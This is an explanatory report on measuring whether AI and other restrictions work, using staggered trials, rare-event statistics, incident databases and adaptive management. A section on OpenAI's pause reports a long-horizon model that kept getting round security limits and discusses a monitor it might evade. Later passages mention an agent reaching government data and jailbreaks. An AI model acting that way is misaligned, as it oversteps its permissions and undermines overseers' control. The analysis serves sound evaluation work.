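Users who notice the pattern can also wait for an unrestricted week. Suppose there would be 9 incidents per 10,000 sessions in unrestricted weeks and 8 in restricted ones if nobody waited. If fraudsters delay enough activity to shift one incident per 10,000 sessions from restricted to unrestricted weeks, the rates become 10 and 7. The restriction then appears to prevent 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions when it prevents 1. Unpredictable switching makes waiting harder, but users who can see whether the restriction is on may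 still wait until it is off.

### Relaxing an AI rule branch by branch

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies a staggered design to a rule about AI, although the rule required people to use a system instead of limiting their use. A large Chinese medical-device company had built an AI assistant for its staff. At the end of March 2025, the company ordered about 5,000 employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month, with fines for those who repeatedly fell short. After complaints, headquarters cut the target to 100 in July.

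Headquarters announced the cut in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched immediately, 8 later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the lower and higher targets in the same month.

| Monthly outcome | Effect of the lower target |
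|---|---|
| All queries per employee | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Work-related queries that were not repeats | −2.7, not statistically significant |
| Sales, for sales staff | +7% |

About 90% of the lost queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. An evaluator who counted only queries would have seen a 30% fall and might have concluded that lowering the target had damaged AI adoption.

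The estimated fall in useful queries is small but uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 queries to a rise of about 6, and a fall of 12 would be nearly a fifth of the switching branches' initial useful queries. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend, the fall became larger and marginally significant, though repeated and off-task queries still accounted for most of the total decline. The sales figures come from only eight branches, but dropping any one of them made little difference.

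Nobody assigned the switching dates at random, so a branch manager who listened to staff might have both switched early and done other things that improved sales. Gong and colleagues found that branch characteristics did not predict when a branch switched, and that usage and sales followed similar trends beforehand. The similar trends are more reassuring than the first result, which is fairly weak evidence with only 42 branches. Employees in branches that eventually switched averaged 88 queries a month before the cut, compared with 67 in the others, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

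The study estimates the effect of relaxing the target but provides little evidence about the effect of introducing it, because the original target began in every branch at once. The two effects are unlikely to be equal and opposite. The share of employees who had tried the assistant rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 59.1% at the end of June. Many of them probably tried it because of the target, and they would still have that experience under a lower target.

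### Extending the restriction to a new group

An authority can also learn by applying the restriction to people it has not yet reached. Suppose the comparison region, with 8 incidents per 10,000 sessions, now adopts the same restriction as its neighbour:

| | Before the second region adopts | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second region | 8 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| First region, restricted throughout | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
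| Difference | 1 | −2 | −3 |

In an ordinary BACI study, the comparison group never has the intervention. Here it has the intervention all along. Kim and Lee (2019), in *Difference in differences in reverse*, examine this arrangement, which Lee and Sawada (2020), in *Review on Difference in Differences*, also cover. The calculation is the usual one:

effect = (later adopter after − later adopter before) − (earlier adopter after − earlier adopter before)

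With the invented figures, this is −2.5 − 0.5 = −3. The assumption and the meaning of the answer change. The evaluator must assume that the second region, if it had been restricted all along, would have changed by as much as the first region did. Its rate would then have risen by 0.5 to reach 5.5, so it would have started at 5.0. It actually started at 8, which makes the effect −3. This is the effect the restriction would have had on the second region in the earlier period, before the region adopted it.

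Kim and Lee applied the method to a South Korean law limiting working hours, which covered large firms first and small firms a year later. They used the large firms as the always-treated comparison group and found that the law reduced working hours while real weekly wages rose. According to the formula, these are effects on workers in small firms in the year before the law covered them.

An evaluator usually wants to know what the restriction did for the first region, which requires also assuming that it would have had the same effect in both regions. Under that assumption, the first region would have had 10 incidents instead of 7 without the restriction, and the two regions would have started 2 apart. The full table shows that they started 3 apart and that the effect on the first region was −4. The assumption therefore gives an estimate of −3, which is off by 1 but much closer than the raw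 difference of −1 between the two regions.

The method also fails if the restriction's effect in the first region is still growing. Suppose enforcement there keeps improving, so its rate falls from 7 to 6 instead of rising to 7.5. The formula then gives −2.5 + 1 = −1.5, half the previous estimate, although nothing about the second region has changed. The evaluator should wait until the first region's effect has stabilized, or add several regions at different times and check whether the estimates are similar.

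Choosing the next regions at random is even safer, if some can stay unrestricted while others adopt the restriction. Comparing the two groups then gives the effect on the new regions without relying on the first region. The reverse calculation is most useful when all the other regions adopt the restriction together, leaving no unrestricted group to compare them with.

### OpenAI's pause and return

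OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an AI model that can work on a task unsupervised for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes persisted in getting round security limits where earlier models had given up. The existing safety tests had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused its staff's access, made several changes and then restored limited access.

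Comparing the periods of access before and after the restriction is more useful than comparing harm with and without access, though the restriction might allow both. By the second period, OpenAI had trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, made it easier for users to see what the model was doing, and added a monitor that can halt the session. The monitor examines a whole sequence of actions, while many older controls look only at single steps. Any improvement between the two periods could come from one or more of these changes.

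OpenAI reports that it has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks before publication. It does not give the number of sessions before or after the pause, the number of earlier incidents or the dates of the pause. If serious incidents had previously happened about once a month, there would be a 37% chance of a month without any, even with no improvement. Staff who knew about the incidents may also have given the model safer tasks.

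The new monitor also detects harm, which should raise the number of recorded incidents, so finding no serious ones is somewhat encouraging. But a model that evades the monitor triggers no alert, and when the monitor halts a session, nobody learns what the model would have done next.

OpenAI also tested the safeguards on a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. This is better evidence for the safeguards than the quiet weeks, because it compares similar situations. However, the test covers only failures OpenAI already knew about, and the company notes that the model does not always repeat its actions when a case is replayed.

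OpenAI could learn more by running the new monitor over random samples of stored sessions from before and after the pause, and having people review some of the sessions it didn't flag. To separate the monitor's effect from the new training's, OpenAI could re-run the old and new versions of the model in a sealed test environment, each with and without the monitor. Doing this with live access would expose real systems to a version that OpenAI had already judged unsafe.

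### When lifting would cause too much harm

Lifting many restrictions could harm people, so an authority can estimate the harm before starting a trial. If the ten districts where the restriction is lifted have 200,000 sessions in three months, and lifting it adds 2.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, the trial will cause about 50 incidents. A good estimate of the restriction's effect may justify 50 rude answers, but it does not justify 50 cases of encouraged self-harm. No authority should lift a ban on sexual images of children to measure the ban's effect.

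The case for a trial is stronger when the restriction's effect is uncertain. Haines and colleagues argued that continuing an untested service also carries a risk, since the money might have helped patients elsewhere. Restrictions can do harm too, such as when a filter meant to block dangerous medical requests also refuses people who need ordinary advice.

As precautions, the hospitals agreed on stopping rules in advance, and senior clinicians outside the research team monitored the data. Staff could also give a patient weekend treatment if the case met criteria clinicians had set beforehand, which happened 14 times in each trial. A third hospital site did not take part because of local opposition. An AI company could similarly keep the restriction for users who show signs of crisis and agree in advance on the harm rate at which it would reinstate the restriction for everyone. Exceptions for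 individual patients or users narrow what the trial measures. If they cover most of the people the restriction protects, the trial may find no effect even though lifting the restriction completely would be dangerous.

If a restriction cannot be lifted, an authority can tighten it for some randomly chosen users. For example, if an image generator allows 50 images a day, half of its users could be limited to 25. This exposes nobody to more of the original harm, although it inconveniences some users and could drive them to less careful services. The result applies only to the step from 50 to 25. If the lower limit brings no further benefit, the limit of 50 may still be useful, because it may already prevent most of the harm that any limit can.

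Another option is to lift the restriction only for people or tasks that pose little risk. A company that filters chemistry questions could stop filtering secondary-school topics but continue to filter anything related to weapons. This would show how many legitimate questions the filter had been blocking, but hardly anything about the attacks it was designed to prevent.

For the most dangerous capabilities, the only acceptable way to remove a safeguard may be to re-run the system in a sealed environment, even though this cannot measure harm to people. Whether an authority should accept the risk of a live trial also depends on how the result would change its decisions.

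## Judging a restriction when the harm is rare

Authorities restrict some AI systems to prevent harms too severe to risk in a live trial, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. These harms are also so rare that counting them, even over many years and with good earlier records, shows little about whether a restriction works.

### What a quiet year shows

Suppose a country had two serious incidents a year on average before a restriction and none in the year after it. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is *m*, the chance of seeing none is

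P(0) = e^−m

If a country averages two incidents a year and the restriction does nothing, the Poisson probability of no incidents in the first year is e^−2, or about 13.5%. The probability of one or none is about 41%, so a fall from two incidents to one is hardly any evidence that the restriction worked.

A similar calculation gives a limit on how common a harm could be when nobody has seen it. If each of *n* independent trials has a small probability *p* of harm, the chance of seeing none is about e^−np. That chance is about 5% when *np* is 3, so the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. An evaluator who reads 30,000 randomly chosen chatbot sessions and finds no dangerous help can rule out a rate above about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the chatbot has 500 million sessions a year, a rate at that limit would still mean about 50,000 cases a year.

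*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim of "zero events" by asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If reviewers of chatbot sessions would spot only half of the dangerous answers, the upper limit on the rate of such answers doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

The limit can also be far higher than the true rate, so it is not an estimate of that rate. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the limit is 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using the limit to label a side effect's frequency, as regulators advise, can make the side effect look more common than it is.

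### How long a count takes

Suppose the evaluator knows that the earlier rate was exactly two harmful incidents a year. Using a one-sided exact Poisson test, the evaluator concludes that harm fell only if a count as low as the one observed, or lower, would have less than a 5% chance under the old rate.

| Years after the restriction | Incidents expected at the old rate | Highest count that passes the test | Chance of detecting a 50% fall | Chance of detecting a 90% fall |
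|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None, since even zero fails | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 14% | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 44% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 79% | Over 99% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a restriction that halves the rate of a rare harm, that takes roughly ten years of observation, but most AI systems change within ten months.

An evaluator who has to estimate the earlier rate from records needs even longer. Detecting a halving takes about 18 years of records before the restriction and 18 years after it, by the standard approximation for comparing two counts. With less than about nine years of earlier records, no amount of later data gives an 80% chance of detecting the halving, because later data don't reduce the uncertainty about the old rate.

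### Slowing ships to save whales

American officials faced this problem with a rule to protect the North Atlantic right whale, a species with a few hundred animals left. Since December 2008, ships at least 65 feet long have had to travel at 10 knots or less in certain areas and seasons. Silber and Bettridge (2012), in *An Assessment of the Final Rule to Implement Vessel Speed Restrictions*, report that known ship strikes had killed or seriously injured about two right whales a year. The rule was due to expire after five years, and officials wanted an assessment two years before that, so the count of deaths and serious injuries covered only 2009 and 2010.

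In *Frequency of Whale and Vessel Collisions on the US Eastern Seaboard*, Pace (2011) got more cases by counting deaths and serious injuries from ship strikes among four species of large whale along the whole coast. There were 55 from 2000 to 2010. By one method, the average time between strikes was 62 days before the rule and 88 days after it, but another method gave a difference of only three days. Pace called the evidence for an improvement meager and advised waiting for at least five years of data.

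His simulations gave a 2.5% chance of detecting a halving after two years and an 80% chance after five. The 2.5% looks too low, because a test with a 5% threshold should give a positive result about 5% of the time even when nothing has changed. By a rough calculation, simply comparing the two counts would have detected a halving a little under half the time, so his regression method was probably a poor choice for such a short period.

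Pooling species and places can make a restriction's effect harder to detect. If half of the strikes happened outside the restricted areas, a rule that halved strikes inside them would reduce the total by only a quarter.

Silber and Bettridge still recommended keeping speed restrictions, based more on the speed of ships than on the number of dead whales. A whale is more likely to survive being hit by a slower ship, and the share of voyages that stayed below 11 knots throughout rose from 32% in 2009 to 53% in 2011.

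### Measuring something more common

Medical researchers call a measure like ship speed a surrogate endpoint. They use surrogates because trials of rare outcomes take too long, but a treatment can improve the surrogate and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with death from heart disease. Regulators approved it, and later trials found that it increased deaths.

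A correlation between the surrogate and the harm is therefore not enough. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that cancer researchers also use patient data from earlier trials to check whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the final outcome. Nobody has a set of past AI restrictions with known effects on catastrophic harm, so evaluators have to argue for this link instead of testing it.

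Near misses are events that could have ended in serious harm but did not, such as when an employee stops an AI agent from deleting a company's records. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations make near misses easy to report and treat them as data about the health of the whole system. A fall in near misses implies a fall in harm if people report them as readily as before and still catch the same share of dangerous events. Suppose staff catch 95 of 100 dangerous events a year, leaving five disasters. A new safeguard cuts the events to 80, but staff trust it and check less carefully, so they catch only 70. Near misses fall by about a quarter, while disasters double to ten.

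Counting attempts, such as requests for help with a weapon, is a good substitute for counting harms if the people who stop trying were as likely to succeed as those who continue, but often they were not. If a restriction deters 900 curious teenagers and none of the 100 serious attackers, attempts fall by 90% and the harm may not change. Attempts are also hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and note that attackers do not identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

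An intermediate step is something that has to happen before the harm can. Fewer people completing the step means less harm as long as attackers have no easy way around it and the restriction does not make later steps easier. In the whale example, this would not hold if the whales moved to feed outside the restricted areas, because strikes could then increase even if every ship inside those areas obeyed the speed limit.

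For biological weapons, one intermediate step is learning to do the laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with AI models and the internet (about four people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). Success was rare even at this intermediate step, so the trial could not rule out AI nearly doubling the success rate.

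### Asking experts what would have happened

When there is nothing suitable to count, evaluators can ask experts to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Bolam and colleagues estimated that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions since 1993. Fifteen species did die out or probably did, so they concluded that extinction rates would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as high without conservation.

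The Forecasting Research Institute took a similar approach to AI in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

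These figures suggest that the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but they do not separate the effect of the restrictions on AI from that of the screening. The experts' estimates also could not be refuted soon, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely at either level of risk. Its chance is 96% if the annual risk is 0.4% and 88% if it is 1.25%.

We can check experts' forecasts on questions that resolve sooner, and their record there is mixed. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the Active Site trial, however, they overestimated how well novices with AI would do. The median forecast from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) was that 27% would succeed, about five times the real figure. Virologists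 did worst, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters did best, with 16%.

The experts on the panel agreed much more closely about the risk of an outbreak after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This agreement is reassuring only if they were responding to the results rather than to each other's forecasts.

A lower expert estimate implies a lower risk only if the experts know something about how well the restriction works. If they assume it works because a company calls it strong, their estimates will fall after any confident announcement, even one about a safeguard that users can easily bypass. Asking for separate estimates of attempts, successes and deaths makes this assumption easier to find.

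### What incident databases count

AI incident databases hold thousands of dated cases, so they might seem a better source than opinion. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm).

The number of entries in each database depends heavily on how it finds cases. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and 123 named contributors sent in 84% of them, so the count could fall if a few of them stopped submitting. The OECD's monitor uses software to sort news articles, and may record one incident several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

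Before a case appears in either database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these six stages, only 1.6% would appear. A change at any one stage would alter the count even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

The share of incidents that gets reported also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while journalists may stop covering individual incidents as AI becomes routine. A gradual loss of interest would make almost any restriction look effective after a few years.

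Comparing countries does not solve this. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* examines another database, AIAAIC, in which 46.9% of incidents were in the United States and 5.9% in China. That difference probably reflects where the contributors read the news more than where AI does harm.

New laws will change the counts again. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a US bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, so reports could rise even if no one is harmed. Australia is considering mandatory reporting after an OpenAI agent gained access to government data in June 2026. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September. An evaluator who counted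 that summer's incidents at the end of July would have missed it.

The databases also don't measure how much people use the systems, so incident counts can't be converted into rates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet, but this could be because so many people use ChatGPT.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the total number of American conversations about suicide and self-harm. They calculated about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, using OpenAI's figures and estimates of user numbers. They estimated that 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 had a harmful or inadequate answer, so the share fell from 60% to 33%. However, they obtained the harmful totals by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rates in OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases. The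 fall in the share therefore restates OpenAI's test results and cannot independently confirm that its safeguards worked.

### Two explanations for an uneventful period

If no harm occurs after a restriction, its supporters can say that it worked and its critics can say that the danger was never serious. The invented rates below show that a period without harm gives little evidence for either claim.

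| Situation | Incidents a year under the restriction | Chance of one quiet year | Chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger was real, restriction does nothing | 2 | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| Danger was real, restriction prevents 90% | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| Danger was overstated, restriction does nothing | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

Five years with no known incident almost rule out the possibility that the danger was serious and the restriction useless. They barely help distinguish a restriction that worked from one that was unnecessary, though they slightly favour the critics' view that it was unnecessary. These conclusions assume that someone would have noticed an incident. An attack that takes three years to prepare would not show up in the first two years whether or not the restriction worked.

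Evidence from places without the restriction is more useful. If people there have equal access to similar systems and equally strong motives, and nothing happens there either, the danger was probably overstated. If incidents continue there, the restriction becomes the more likely explanation for their absence where it applies. Investigators can also look at what the restriction stopped. A blocked attempt by someone with a plan, materials and relevant skills supports the view that the danger was real, but even many blocked requests from curious users do not.

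Evaluators can also test whether the system would help an attacker if it had no safeguards. In the Active Site trial, some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards removed, so refusals are unlikely to fully explain why AI made no clear difference. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The trial is evidence that the models of summer 2025 gave novices less help than many experts had feared, but a restriction introduced that summer may now apply to much more capable models.

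## Running the restriction as adaptive management

Authorities usually have to decide whether to keep, change or lift a restriction while the evidence is still weak. A trial may have given only a rough estimate, or the harm may be so rare that several years without an incident prove little. Putting off the decision leaves the current rule in place. Under adaptive management, authorities expect to face the same decision again and try to improve the evidence each time. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, sums this up as "implementing policies as experiments".

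### The cycle

A group led by the ecologist C. S. Holling developed adaptive management in the 1970s for problems such as fisheries and forest pests, and described it in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978). The steps below loosely follow a list that *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) compiled from earlier guides. The examples use the invented region with twenty districts.

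1. State the objective. The authority might aim for no more than 8 harmful incidents per 10,000 sessions, while the chatbot refuses no more than 1% of ordinary requests.
2. Write down rival predictions. One adviser predicts that lifting the restriction in a district would add 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions. Another predicts no change.
3. Choose an action, preferably one for which the predictions differ. Keeping the restriction everywhere would not show which adviser is right, but lifting it in some districts could.
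4. Monitor the results, with the same definitions and counting methods throughout.
5. Update the probability of each prediction.
6. Act on triggers, which are results that the authority has agreed in advance will lead to a particular change.

The updating step uses Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the current probability that the restriction works, *L* the chance of seeing the new data if it works, and *L′* the chance of seeing them if it does nothing. Then

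new *p* = *L* × *p* / (*L* × *p* + *L′* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose the authority starts with a 50% probability that the restriction works. The first month's figures are three times as likely if the restriction works as if it does nothing, so the probability rises to 75%. The second month's figures are twice as likely if it does nothing, so the probability falls to 60%. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, recommend this method because it carries evidence from one cycle into the next. They contrast it with conventional tests that treat each year separately. The contrast is slightly unfair, since analysts can pool several years in a conventional test too.

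Triggers matter because people become attached to a policy once it is running. *Expect the Unexpected* (IIASA, 1979), a summary of Holling's book, describes how a large investment creates a commitment that grows until the programme is extremely hard to change.

*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) describes one example, a $300 million programme that Canada began in 1974 to increase its salmon. Most of the money for the experimental first phase went to large hatcheries. The hatcheries did well at first, but later far fewer of their fish survived at sea. The programme's biologists blamed warm water. When critics pointed out that wild salmon in the same sea had not declined consistently, defenders suggested that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warmth. Walters and Holling thought that testing this would take at least 25 years of starting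 new hatcheries at different times. If the programme had agreed at the start to stop building hatcheries if survival fell a set amount below that of wild salmon, its defenders would have had less room for a new explanation.

A good trigger also makes clear when the authority should leave the policy alone. *Intervene or wait?* (Bach, Minderman and colleagues, 2022) simulated a manager trying to protect a wild animal population from 40 farmers, who killed the animals to save their crops. One version of the manager revised the rules at every opportunity. Another revised them only if the population was outside a set range, or if the latest trend would take it outside by the next count. The second version did at least as well and saved money. However, this manager counted the animals without error, and in the simulation waiting led to a bigger budget later. An authority with noisy monthly figures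 for AI incidents would need to average several months before projecting a trend.

### Passive and active forms

Walters and Holling distinguish two forms of adaptive management from trial and error. In the passive form, managers choose the policy that looks best based on their single best explanation of the problem, and revise that explanation as results come in. In the active form, they consider several explanations and may choose a policy partly because its results would show which one is right.

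Passive management has two weaknesses. As in a before-after study, managers can credit the policy with changes that had other causes. The results can also keep appearing to support a mistaken belief, because a right and a wrong explanation may predict the same results while the policy stays the same. If a company believes its filter is essential and never switches it off, a low rate of harm will fit that belief whether or not the filter does anything.

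By 1985, the Florida Everglades had lost most of their wading birds. That year, water managers began releasing water into the national park in a more natural seasonal pattern because they assumed that unnatural flows had caused the decline. Walters and Holling suggested two other possibilities: white ibises might have moved their nests to the Carolinas, or the birds might have depended on marshes at the edge of the Everglades, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either was right, the birds would not recover, and monitoring inside the area would not show why. Similarly, a company that blames new users for scams may limit new accounts and monitor only those, while the scams continue from stolen older accounts.

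Passive management is also slow. *Incorporating experiments into management to facilitate rapid learning about climate change adaptation* (Nadeau, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) criticises trying one measure, waiting for it to fail and then trying another. It recommends running several at once and assigning them to sites at random. An AI company could give some users a warning, others a daily limit and the rest neither. It could then learn without delaying action, and at least one of the measures might work.

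Westgate and colleagues point out that the passive form is usually easier to carry out than the active form, and is the logical choice when further information would hardly improve the results. The authority therefore needs some idea of how useful that information would be before it chooses between them.

### What an answer is worth

Walters and Holling recommend listing the possible outcomes of each policy under each explanation. In this invented example, a restriction is equally likely to prevent 4 units of harm per period or none. The authority considers the burden on ordinary users and companies as bad as 1.5 units of harm per period. The figures show the net benefit per period.

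| Policy | If the restriction works | If it does nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Lift it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

Without more evidence, the authority should keep the restriction, for an average benefit of 0.5 per period. If the authority already knew whether the restriction worked, it would keep it only if it did, for an average benefit of 1.25. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.75 per period.

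Lifting the restriction in half the units (districts, for example) for one period gives up half of the 0.5, or 0.25. If that trial revealed the truth, the authority would gain an average of 0.75 in every later period, which would more than make up for the loss within the first of them.

Real trials are less reliable. If the trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the restriction works, the gain falls from 0.75 to 0.35 per period. At 62.5% it falls to zero. The restriction is worth keeping as long as the probability that it works is above 37.5%, because 37.5% of 4 is 1.5. A trial that is right only 60% of the time has no value for this decision, because a negative result would lower the probability from 50% to 40% and the authority would still keep the restriction.

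Whether a trial is worthwhile also depends on prior confidence. If the authority is already 90% sure that the restriction works, keeping it is worth 2.1 per period and perfect information adds only 0.15. The trial would then lose 1.05, which would take seven later periods to recover. That wait might be acceptable for a fishery, but an AI company may have replaced the system by then.

Walters and Holling also calculated how large an experiment should be. In their example, a manager has ten similar units, and a new policy would either raise the yield of each by 20% or halve it. If the manager had to treat all ten alike and could learn nothing, the new policy would be worth choosing only if the chance of the bad outcome was below 2/7, or about 29%. When they included the value of learning, the best choice was to try the policy in all ten units if that chance was no more than about 45%, and in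 fewer units as it rose further. The best number was lower if the units' yields tended to rise and fall together, because each unit then provided less separate evidence. Districts that all use the same chatbot would also provide less separate evidence.

### When a wrong choice can't be undone

These calculations assume that the authority can put the restriction back. Suppose people in the trial units download a copy of the AI system and keep it, so that the restriction can never work there again. Even if the trial shows that the restriction works, the authority can then use it in only half the units. The average benefit after the trial falls from 1.25 per period to 0.625, only slightly more than the 0.5 from never running the trial.

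A smaller trial is better in this situation. Lifting the restriction in a tenth of the units would leave an average of 1.125 per period, provided that so few units were still enough to show whether the restriction is needed. But if the copies spread everywhere, even a tiny trial would destroy the restriction, and the authority might learn that it had needed the restriction when it could no longer act on that knowledge.

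Irreversibility can also justify keeping a restriction that probably does nothing. If the chance that it works is only 30%, keeping it loses 0.3 per period on average, so an authority that could reinstate it would normally lift it. But if lifting is permanent and another country's experience will settle the question after one period, waiting loses 0.3 once and then gains an average of 0.75 per period. The case for waiting depends on that evidence arriving. If nobody is collecting any, the authority loses 0.3 in every period.

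Restrictions can also do permanent damage. A small company may go bankrupt while its product is off the market, or patients may miss help they needed at the time. The authority should therefore ask which mistake it could correct later instead of assuming that the stricter option is always the safe one.

Walters and Holling thought it hard to justify looking only at the worst possible outcome instead of the average, as some decision makers would, in public policy, where officials represent people with varied interests. But they acknowledged that decision theorists had no generally accepted procedure for using the odds and outcomes to choose the best public policy. Averages are least convincing when the worst outcome is an epidemic and the probabilities are little more than guesses.

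### The record in conservation

Conservationists write about adaptive management far more often than they do it. Westgate and colleagues found 1,336 articles on the subject up to October 2011. Only 61 explicitly claimed to put it into practice, describing 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Agencies may have run other projects without publishing anything, so the true number is probably higher, but unpublished projects are of little help to anyone else.

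Carl Walters, Holling's co-author, reported similar results. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997), he counted 25 planning exercises that he had joined over twenty years. Seven led to large experiments, only two of which he considered well designed. In another seven, the participants kept building more detailed computer models instead of changing anything in the field. He later looked at about 100 attempts in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters, 2007) and called most of them failures because nobody ever ran an experiment. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of organising the programme.

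American agencies have often promised to learn without designing their plans for it. The law professors Robert Fischman and J.B. Ruhl read 53 court decisions about adaptive management, and Indiana University's *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (2015) summarises their findings. They called the usual practice "AM Lite". One judge rejected a plan for irrigation in California's Central Valley because it set no threshold at which the loss of an endangered fish's habitat would trigger more protection. Another criticised promises to take unspecified action at dams on the Columbia River. Plans that reach court are probably worse than average, or at least more controversial, so these cases do not show how common the problem is.

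Johnson and Pine argue that such failures are a predictable result of how institutions treat their staff. Managers risk criticism if they admit uncertainty or change course, but are safe if they follow procedure. Their article draws on professional experience and earlier literature rather than new data, but it fits Walters's account. It also fits *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, in which Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues reviewed 65 papers. Of the obstacles that had empirical support, 73% concerned the process itself, such as unclear goals or too few staff, 14% concerned laws and institutions, and 13% concerned the ecosystem. These figures reflect how often papers mentioned an obstacle, not how much damage it did.

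Duck hunting in the United States is a rare success for adaptive management. Since 1995, officials have kept several competing models of the duck population, updated the probability of each one every year, and used the results to set the hunting rules. Even so, Johnson and Pine report that managers spent years trying to maximise the sustainable harvest before they realised that hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying the hunt. A company could similarly pursue the wrong goal if it counts harmful answers instead of harm to users.

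The duck programme suits adaptive management because the decision is made again every year. Johnson and Pine would use the method only if the decision recurs, the authority has the legal power to act, the parties can agree on objectives, and the options are limited. Scientists must also be able to predict and monitor the results, and the authority must be free to change its decision. A chatbot filter that a company reviews every quarter could meet all these conditions, but a decision to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download could not, because it is made only once.

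Most of this record concerns programmes that never properly began, so it provides little evidence of how well the method works when carried out. AI companies have one advantage over fisheries agencies, because their systems can automatically record much of what happens. This makes monitoring cheaper, but it does not make managers any more willing to admit that a safeguard they have praised in public may do nothing.

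### Who bears the cost of the experiment?

People affected by a policy can reasonably object that they suffer the harm while others get the knowledge. In the invented example, a trial in half the units gives up only 0.25 on average. But if the restriction works, the trial causes 2 extra units of harm and saves 0.75 in costs for companies and ordinary users. The average hides the fact that the victims and those who benefit are mostly different people.

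Walters's main reply in 1997 was to compare the cost of an experiment with the cost of what might happen without one. Environmental groups wanted power stations on the Hudson River to stop drawing in young fish by building cooling towers, which could cost up to $1 billion. Coordinating the stations' refuelling to test the effect on fish would have cost several million dollars a year. If there was even a 10% chance that a court or legislature would order the towers, the expected cost of refusing to experiment was $100 million. This is a good reason for a company to experiment if it faces a stricter rule, but not for someone whom the present rule already protects.

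Walters also argued that the existing policy may protect rare species less well than people assume. Many AI safeguards may also protect people less well than assumed, but that justifies a test only if there is real doubt. His third reply was that we owe future generations better knowledge, just as we owe them forests and fish. This argument is weaker for AI, because the next generation of users will probably have different systems, and the results may no longer apply. Walters accepted that some experiments would do too much harm. To find out how much fishing affects Pacific halibut, managers would have had to allow heavy fishing while the population was falling.

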